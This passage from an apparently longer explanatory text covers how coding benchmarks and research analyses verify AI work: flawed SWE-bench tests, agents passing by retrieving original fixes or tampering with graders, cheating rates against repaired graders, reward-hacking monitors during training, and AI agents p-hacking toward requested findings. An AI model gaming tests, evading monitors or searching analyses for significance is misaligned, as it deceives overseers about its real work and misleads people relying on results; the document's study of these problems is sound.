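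It returns the item in the middle of the list, which is wrong if the list is out of order. A user writes that `median` should work for any list of numbers, but gives 1 for the list 3, 1, 2. The developer who repairs it adds three tests:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The median of 3, 1, 2 is 2 | Fails | Passes |
| The median of 1, 2, 3 is 2 | Passes | Passes |
| The median of 5 alone is 5 | Passes | Passes |

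An AI system then submits three lines:

```
def median(xs):
    ordered = sorted(xs)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

This function passes all three tests, but it can return the wrong median when a list has an even number of items. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5, which is halfway between the two middle numbers. The tests don't detect the mistake because they only use lists with an odd number of items.

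### What passing tests can show

For any finite set of tests, a wrong program can pass them all, for example by storing the expected answers and returning 0 for every other input. A Lean proof that a `median` function is correct would have to cover every list, and Lean's kernel would reject a proof that left out lists of even length. The proof would still depend on a correct definition of the median, just as the tests depend on what their author expected.

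Tests provide statistical evidence if their inputs are a random sample. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time and 300 random tests 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a program that passes *n* random tests probably has an error rate below 3/*n*. But this rule applies only to inputs like the sampled ones, and the tests in a pull request are not a random sample. A programmer wrote them to check one repair, with certain mistakes in mind, and another programmer or an AI system may make different mistakes.

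### Tests that reject correct patches

Test suites can also reject correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, companies quoted scores on this set when they released new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. They judged 82 of the problems (59.4%) seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of how the original developer had written the repair. In 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI deliberately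 picked problems on which a strong model struggled, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

One flawed problem involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignores type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original fix added but the description never mentions, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails before its behavior is tested. Another problem came from a pull request that fixed three issues at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

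A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. An overly strict test therefore fails a capable model that is new to the problem while passing one that has seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

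OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, which involve larger changes, and the best models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher who made the final judgements found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share could be higher.

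The company Scale AI, which had helped create the benchmark, then repaired it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the suspicious tasks. If the tests checked something that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a patch from the new instructions alone, and the team kept the change only if that patch passed. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89:

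| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | Rejects correct patches |
| Tests check something the instructions omit | 141 | Rejects correct patches |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct patches |
| Tests are too weak | 34 | Accepts wrong patches |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Makes the task easier |
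| Other | 21 | Varies |

The team examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repairs, 18 of them had not been solved by any system. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new version.

By this count, defects that cause false rejections outnumber weak tests by twelve to one. The ratio probably depends partly on how people look for defects. OpenAI selected problems that a model had failed, and one of Scale AI's two audits also started from failed attempts. Searches that start from failures are less likely to find wrong patches that pass, because these look like any other success. Even in OpenAI's July audit, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the 4.1% that the AI agents found.

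### Tests that accept wrong patches

The most direct way to find false acceptances is to ask the code's maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without being told which patches were AI-written.

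The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had once been merged. Review evidently involves judgement, so the researchers divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

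Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers turned down others only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. The result shows how often patches that pass the tests fail to meet a project's standards, which include more than correctness.

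Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied the narrower question of whether a patch can pass a test suite while behaving differently from the original repair. Rajan asked language models to write such patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran the patches on further inputs and compared the results with those of the original repair. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. The rates drop to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted. The models also saw the beginning of the original repair, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32% of the tasks.

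An earlier version of the audit put the first figure at 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that, on three of the fourteen tasks, the patch it had counted as wrong was the correct repair. When a repair is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be correct.

The tests in SWE-Bench Pro V2 have similar gaps. In a sample of 100 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 got a wrong patch past the tests in 23. The 404 hours of human review had done little to close these gaps, since the engineers wrote almost no new tests and, when they recognised that a task's tests were too weak, mostly removed the task.

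Most AI systems try to solve the task rather than attack the test suite, but their patches can pass and still be wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests on five benchmarks. An AI agent compared each patch with the instructions and wrote new tests for any requirement the patch seemed to miss. A new test counted only if the original solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts were wrong. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests that its creators intended to be stronger than inherited ones.

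Rajan also examined DeepSWE, checking 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, which Rajan describes as a lower bound. The gap between the two audits' rates, 43.5% and 0.9%, probably comes more from deciding which differences matter than from the different models and attempts they covered. In Rajan's data, 542 of the patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the original solution on a requirement in the instructions. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. Running the code can show that two programs differ, but deciding whether the difference is an error requires interpreting the instructions, and no person has labelled the disputed cases.

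### Training on weak tests

When a test suite supplies the reward, a false acceptance can affect the model being trained. Rajan examined a public set of recorded attempts that had been used to train a coding agent, each included because it passed its task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the original repairs, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. The estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewers.

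Zhang's comparison suggests that rewards from weak tests need not make a model much worse. One group of models was trained with MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other with a separate, more thorough set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both groups had the same 250 training tasks, settings and amount of computation, with five training runs each. Zhang then used the larger test set to grade both groups on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance, specifying that harm from weak tests would count as small if it was below 1.5 percentage points.

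On those tasks, the models trained on the larger set did better by 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. Results for two other model families were consistent with this, though the estimate for one of them was less precise.

Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in which the main model earned a reward under the original tests for a program that the larger set rejected. About half of these programs, 47.57%, were actually wrong, with a margin of error from 36% to 61%. Most of the others exposed faults in the larger set, which sometimes rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, or ran out of time. Zhang's first estimate was 68.84%, but it fell as the review found more of these faults. The experiment therefore compared weak tests with stronger but imperfect ones.

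The small gap should be judged against the small gains from training, which raised the models' scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by less on HumanEval. Weak tests therefore had little improvement to reduce, and a gap of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of the gain. Zhang also trained two of the model families for 800 steps instead of 400 and found no growth in the share of rewards going to false acceptances, but the test on one family could easily have missed a moderate increase. This design has not been used to test larger models or longer tasks.

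The experiment also produced a method for finding weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model before training and noted the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Tests that are too strict also waste training, because a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a training collection built from real repositories. Of the tasks that the model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct patches, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks too difficult for a model may therefore be one whose tests reject correct solutions.

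### Training agents that look for the answer

Zhang's models wrote one short program per attempt and had no tools. A coding agent can run commands, read files and sometimes use the internet, which gives it ways to pass the tests without working out a repair. It may find the original repair online or in the project's records, interfere with the tests or the grading program, or tailor its code to tests it can see.

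The Qwen team studied these shortcuts in its own models after removing later versions of the code from the repositories and disabling internet access on tasks that didn't need it. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the grading program passed less often than average. Only 4.32% of attempts retrieved material containing a solution, but 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts.

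The team then added a monitor to the training. It recorded each attempt's commands, internet use and file changes, compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when it found a match. Throughout training, an AI reviewer read samples of new attempts, and the team added any recurring shortcut to the list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of all attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
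|---|---|---|
| Passed without a suspicious pattern | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a suspicious pattern | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two, and it shows the score a benchmark would report if it only ran the tests. That benchmark would score the model trained without the monitor nearly eight points higher, even though that model solved far fewer tasks without a shortcut. As the unmonitored model trained, its test pass rate could stay high while the rate at which it passed without a shortcut fell sharply.

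The drop to 0.56% may be overstated, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards. A model trained this way could learn shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The reviewer's updates reduce this risk, but a separate monitor that wasn't used in training would give better evidence. The rise in clean passes may also be overstated, since a pass with an undetected shortcut counts as clean.

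In a separate experiment, the team used an AI judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests before training. This improved results on two of the SWE-bench versions but barely changed them on Verified.

### Why weak tests did little harm in one case and much in the other

Zhang found that false acceptances did almost no harm, while the Qwen team found that they did a great deal and concluded that checking code has become harder than writing it. Both findings can be right because they involve different kinds of false acceptance.

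Exploiting any one gap in Zhang's tests earned a reward on only one task, but looking up the original repair works on any task where the repair can be found. Rewards from many tasks therefore strengthen the same habit, as they did with the use of the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

The two studies also measured different things. Zhang graded the models on new tasks with the larger test set to see whether they had become worse at programming. The Qwen team counted the ways its models passed. A model could program as well as before and still look up the answer whenever it can.

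Experiments with agents on real repositories have so far given mixed evidence on whether ordinary gaps in tests matter more at a larger scale. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that closing the gaps that let wrong patches through made no detectable difference to performance on unseen tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened the tests for about 4,900 tasks from three collections, trained one model on the original tests and another on the stronger ones, and found signs that the behaviour rewarded by the original tests carried over less well to unseen tasks.

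### Adding tests

Language models can now add tests to a weak test suite with little effort, but the new tests are often wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that could be checked failed on the correct repair. Common causes included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the documentation. A language-model judge did not filter the tests reliably. In 61 cases where the judge decided that a test blocked its target patch, Rajan could check the decision by running the code, and 31 of these decisions were correct.

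Running each new test on both patches is a better filter, since a useful test must pass on the correct repair and fail on the wrong one. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data.

A test that passes on the original repair can still reject other correct patches, as the test that imports `get_annotation` does. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) deals with this by running new tests on programs already known to be correct. Some of its generated tests caught wrong programs but were so slow that most correct programs timed out. Others used inputs outside the task's specification. Its procedure drops a small number of such tests, or discards the task if that isn't enough.

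Test writers also struggle to predict which mistakes to test for. Yao and colleagues tried an existing method that strengthens a test suite before anyone submits a patch. It caught 9.9% of the wrong patches that their own audit identified on three benchmarks. A smaller version of the audit, which examined a few submitted patches per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. However, the full audit confirmed only about half of the patches that this version rejected, largely because ambiguous instructions left room for disagreement. Writing tests in response to submissions also keeps changing the acceptance rule, which makes scores from different months harder to compare.

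### Hiding the tests and isolating the grader

SWE-bench hid its tests from the models, but an agent could still pass them without solving the task by finding the original fix or altering the computer that runs the tests. SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocks all internet access except the connection to the model. It also copies the finished patch to a fresh computer environment before grading, so changes outside the patch have no effect. With internet access open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. Isolation doesn't remove what a model memorised in training or detect tricks inside the patch itself.

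*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines isolation with repeated attacks. One AI agent tries to get full marks without doing the task, and another changes the grading program to block the exploit. Before accepting the change, the system confirms that known honest solutions still pass and that a new agent can still solve the task from the instructions. The attacks then resume on the revised version. The agents in this loop used a weaker model than the agents that attacked the final version.

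On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Claude Opus 5 had these rates of success per attempt:

| Claude Opus 5's aim | Original | After isolation | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheat without seeing the grading program | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat after reading the grading program | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

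The repairs hardly affected honest work, though harming it is the usual danger of making tests stricter. But the bottom row shows that much of the protection came from keeping the grading program secret, since an attacker that could read the repaired program still beat it in most attempts. Training may gradually erode that secrecy, because each reward gives the model a little information about what the grader accepts.

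In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) point out that engineers in OpenAI's 2024 review flagged 61.1% of the sampled SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. To avoid such mismatches from the start, they derive both the instructions and the tests in their own benchmark from an existing document, such as the official specification of a programming language. The tests check only the program's outward behaviour, so the names of internal functions don't matter. Agents can use some public checks while they work, but hidden checks decide the result in most tasks. This approach suits software with a detailed specification, which most bug reports lack.

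### Reviewing how an agent got its result

The remaining option is to examine how the agent produced the patch as well as the patch itself, as the Qwen team's monitor did. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. A program searched each record for signs of a shortcut, one language model judged whether the agent had earned its pass, and a second challenged that verdict. An attempt counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a specific shortcut and that the shortcut had affected the grade.

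On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved finding the original solution, often in the repository's stored history. The models ran under different conditions, including different internet access, so the models themselves may not account for all of these changes. Passing fewer tasks doesn't fully explain Fable 5.1's drop, because the rate also fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed.

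Luo and colleagues also tried to close the loopholes they found. In their case studies, blocking the exact route an agent had used was not enough, because the same solution was still available by another route. They therefore ran new agents on each repaired task and reviewed those attempts too.

The reviewers can also be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and disagreed in five cases about whether the pass was legitimate. Their system matched every label on which the two fully agreed, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

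Reviewing the work is more useful against shortcuts than against ordinary mistakes, because shortcuts leave traces in the record of commands and files. An agent could write the faulty `median` function after reading the right files and running sensible checks, and nothing in its record would look suspicious. Finding that error still requires a test on a list with an even number of items.

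## Experiments whose analysis is fixed in advance

Researchers have to collect data to find out whether a drug slows leukaemia or a training programme helps people find work, because computation alone can't settle such questions. Chance affects the data, so a useless drug sometimes does well. An experiment can still serve as a verifier if researchers write down the acceptance rule before the data exist, a practice called *preregistration*. They record the hypothesis, the result it predicts, the sample size, the analysis and the threshold for success, and later apply that rule to the data they collect.

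Suppose a woman says she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. The plan is to fill 20 cups, choosing the brand for each by coin toss, and to accept her claim if she names at least 15 correctly. Somebody who only guesses has a 2.1% chance of reaching 15. If the threshold were 14, that chance would be 5.8%.

### What a significant result means

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect, which in the cola test means that she is guessing. The *p-value* of a result is the probability of doing at least that well if the null hypothesis is true. It is 0.021 for 15 correct answers and 0.006 for 16. Many fields call a result *significant* if its p-value is at most 0.05, which limits false acceptances to 5% of the tests in which there is no effect. This threshold is a convention, and particle physicists require a p-value of about one in 3.5 million before they announce a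 discovery.

A sound proof checker never accepts a false theorem, whereas a significance test only limits how often it accepts a false claim. The share of accepted claims that are true depends on the share of tested claims that were true, so a p-value of 0.021 doesn't mean there is a 2.1% chance she was guessing.

Failing the test proves even less, because a taster with real skill can still fail. A taster who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance of getting at least 15 cups right, which is the test's *power* to detect that level of skill. For a taster with the real but modest ability to be right 60% of the time, the chance is only 13%. Researchers therefore need a sample large enough to detect the effect they care about.

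### Why the plan has to come first

Suppose the woman names 13 of the 20 cups correctly, which gives a p-value of 0.13. The researcher notices that she got only one of the first five right, decides that those cups were practice, and reports 12 out of 15, with a p-value of 0.018. A careful experimenter might reasonably have planned to leave out practice cups. But this researcher would have kept the first five if the woman had done well on them, and the p-value of 0.018 is not adjusted for that.

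Each extra option in the analysis gives a researcher another chance to accept a false claim. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of false hypotheses at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. Someone who runs a standard test after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result accepts a false claim about 14% of the time.

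Deliberately searching for a significant result is called *p-hacking*, but researchers can cause the same problem without meaning to. In 2013, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs a single analysis but would have chosen another if the data had looked different.

Time limits how many analyses a person can try by hand, but an AI agent can try far more. In experiments in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent's analysis of a dataset took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Among 1,000 independent analyses of pure noise, about 50 are significant at the 0.05 level, and half the time the smallest p-value is below 0.0007. A reader who sees only the analysis with that p-value would think the evidence was strong.

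### Correcting for repeated looks at the data

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 tests, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk of a false acceptance is at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%, even if the tests overlap. The correction works only if every test is counted, and it is severe when there are many. With 1,000 tests, the threshold falls to 0.00005.

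Another remedy is to hold out part of the data. The researcher explores the rest freely, settles on one analysis, and runs it once on the held-out part. The number of earlier analyses no longer matters, because none of them could pick up chance patterns in data the researcher had not seen. Splitting the data leaves less for each stage, and the held-out part can be used only once, because a researcher who dislikes the result and tries another analysis on it is again choosing an analysis by its result.

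*E-values* let a researcher watch the results as they arrive and stop at any time. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the cola test, the researcher starts at 1 and, after each cup, multiplies by 1.5 for a correct answer or by 0.5 for a wrong one. For a guesser, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, as in a fair bet. The running product then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, whatever the stopping rule. The researcher can therefore accept the claim as soon as the product reaches 20 and keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5%.

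If the first eight answers are correct, the product is 25.6 and the experiment can end there. With one mistake, she needs ten correct answers. But 15 correct out of 20 gives a final product of only 13.7, so a result that passes the original test can fail this one, which is stricter because it allows her to stop early.

Reporting the largest of 20 e-values is still searching. Averaging them is safe, because each has a mean of at most 1 and so does their average.

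### Registered reports

Journals also select for significant results, which are easier to publish. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

A *registered report* removes this filter. The journal reviews the plan before the results exist and commits to publishing the study however it turns out. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

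A rate of 96% is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 80% power would support only 80% of them. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, rejects the idea that psychologists' theories might simply be right, because large replication projects point to bias. The gap of 52 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the format, though, because nobody assigned studies to it at random, and researchers may choose it for risky ideas or for repeating results they already doubt.

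Preregistration has practical weaknesses too. Participants drop out and equipment breaks, so researchers often depart from their plans. This does little harm if they report both the planned analysis and the changed one, but readers will miss an unreported change unless they compare the paper with the plan.

A vague analysis plan does little to stop researchers from choosing a favourable result after seeing the data. If the hypothesis is only that "the programme will improve participants' lives", a researcher with 18 outcome measures can pick the one with the best result. Writing the full analysis code and testing it on made-up data before collecting real data removes most of this freedom. Zhang's preregistered study of weak tests removed some of it by stating in advance how small a difference had to be to count as small.

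Many scientists also object that a fixed plan leaves less room to follow up surprises. The usual answer is that they can explore as much as they like and then test what they find on new data. This works well for experiments on cola, but it works poorly in economic history because researchers can't rerun the past to get new data.

### AI agents that search for significance

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how much AI agents search. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis.

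Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 usable datasets. Testing 18 independent outcomes would produce at least one significant result only 60% of the time, so Luna must have also searched through subgroups or versions of the analysis. Among the other agents, GPT-6.1-Sol reported a significant effect 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. Luna's code itself was sound, because when the researchers ran its programs on new datasets without an effect, they gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected at that significance threshold.

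The request for a compelling finding put some pressure on the agents, although the instructions also encouraged them to discuss the exploratory nature of the result. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

An agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues used this to develop a correction for reported p-values. They reran Luna on hundreds of random subsamples, each a tenth the size of the original dataset. Luna chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of the subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the one it had reported, but on only 0.31% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the rate on all subsamples gives a multiplier for the reported p-value. The median multiplier was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into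 0.19. The correction reduced the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

This took 640 reruns for each analysis and missed many real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected result, with 240 reruns, was significant 49% of the time. When the researcher knows which outcome matters, choosing the test in advance takes less computation and detects real effects more often.

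Reviewing the final report is a poor substitute for fixing the analysis in advance. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The two sides often reached opposite conclusions. On the immigration question, the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Some of the agents' gap remained after Miao's team shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they examined.

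The difference between the two sides was close to zero in the first of ten rounds and grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. A reviewer who sees one sensible analysis can't tell that the agent passed over 99 others. Miao and colleagues therefore propose reporting how extreme a result is among the analyses that agents could reasonably have run. When they applied this measure to the human studies of immigration, 13.5% of them fell in the most extreme 5%.

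Some of this variation is unrelated to belief. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses about stock trading and differed substantially in how they measured the same quantity.

Other studies asked more directly for a particular answer, with mixed results:

- *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents had to look for defensible analyses that supported a hypothesis. Their estimates barely moved, but one agent changed its overall verdict.
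- Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models on simulated hospital mergers with a known effect. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the ones that hints about the desired result swayed most.
- Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, asked chatbots to remove outliers after the fact. Claude consistently refused, ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. All three went along with arbitrary stopping at least 75% of the time.

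People make such requests in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff compare versions of a product. One user asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as dropping unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for these patterns.

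### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, an AI system with built-in error control. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. One language-model agent derives a testable consequence of a hypothesis and designs a test, and another runs the test and reports a p-value. The design agent sees the names of tables and columns but none of the data, so it can't choose a test based on how promising the numbers look.

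POPPER converts each p-value *p* into an e-value with the formula

*e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1),

where *κ* is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the false acceptance rate that the user will tolerate. In the experiments *α* was 0.1, so the product had to reach 10.

In one example, the hypothesis is that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The published figures fit *κ* = 0.5, which makes each e-value 0.5/√*p*:

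| Round | What POPPER tested | P-value | E-value | Published running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is the gene active in the same tissues as the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | None | – | – |
| 4 | Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

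Round 3 produced no p-value. Multiplying the other three e-values gives about 61, twice the published product, so POPPER apparently assigned the failed test a p-value of 1. The published product is well above 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

The guarantee holds only if each test follows from the main hypothesis, meaning that if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, the null hypothesis of every round must be true. Round 2 doesn't meet this condition. T cells, a type of white blood cell, use ZAP70 and make interleukin-2, so both will be more active in tissues with many T cells whether or not one regulates the other.

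POPPER uses a language-model judge to discard irrelevant tests. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, POPPER accepted 8.2% of the false ones and 58% of the true ones with the judge, and 34% of the false ones without it. The p-values also have to be valid. When the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system accepted 78% of the false hypotheses, even though the formula was the same.

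The measured error rates may also be too favourable because Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which destroys every relationship between them. False hypotheses in real research often involve two things that occur together without one causing the other, as in round 2, and shuffled data contain no such cases. The theorem assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data, which is doubtful for public genetic databases that scientists have written about for years.

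Nine computational biologists who tested the same kind of hypothesis had error rates similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long, though nine people are too few to detect a moderate difference in error rates.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

POPPER's published tests used existing data. Other systems propose hypotheses for new laboratory experiments, and Nature published papers on two of them in May 2026. Google DeepMind describes one of these, its Co-Scientist, as a group of AI agents that generate, debate and refine hypotheses. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the other, Robin, has agents that search the literature and another that analyses laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments.

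Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some looked promising in tests on cancer cells. These experiments are evidence for the hypotheses they tested, but weaker evidence of how often Co-Scientist is right. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided the work and prioritised the experiments. The results therefore depend partly on the experts' judgement, and the success rate of the ideas they passed over is unknown.

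In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have automated more of the cycle by adding language models and automated reasoning to a robot scientist called Eve. The system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with little human involvement. An automated laboratory could give a much better estimate of a generator's success rate if it records every hypothesis it tests, including the failures.

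Biological tests are still far slower than a proof checker, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes them as costly and only partly informative. Zitnik also considers the evidence that AI systems learn from one experiment to the next still often anecdotal. AlphaEvolve could score millions of candidates, but a biologist may have the money to test only ten, so choosing those ten well matters more.

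### Rewards that wait for the outcome

Some claims can be checked without a new experiment, by waiting for the outcome. A model can forecast an event, and its developers can reward or penalise it once the outcome is known. The reward has to encourage honest probabilities, as a *proper scoring rule* does. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

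Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose a training method in which a language model would state its reasoning as a series of claims with probabilities. A second model would predict how each claim will turn out and give an immediate, provisional reward. Developers would keep retraining the second model on real outcomes as they arrive.

In one experiment, a generator trained against a fixed scoring model lost 90% of its true performance while its scores rose. When the researchers updated the scoring model with real outcomes for 10% of the answers, the generator ended with six times the true performance of the one trained against the fixed model. They had also preregistered a larger version of an earlier experiment, and they report that it falsified two of their quantitative claims.

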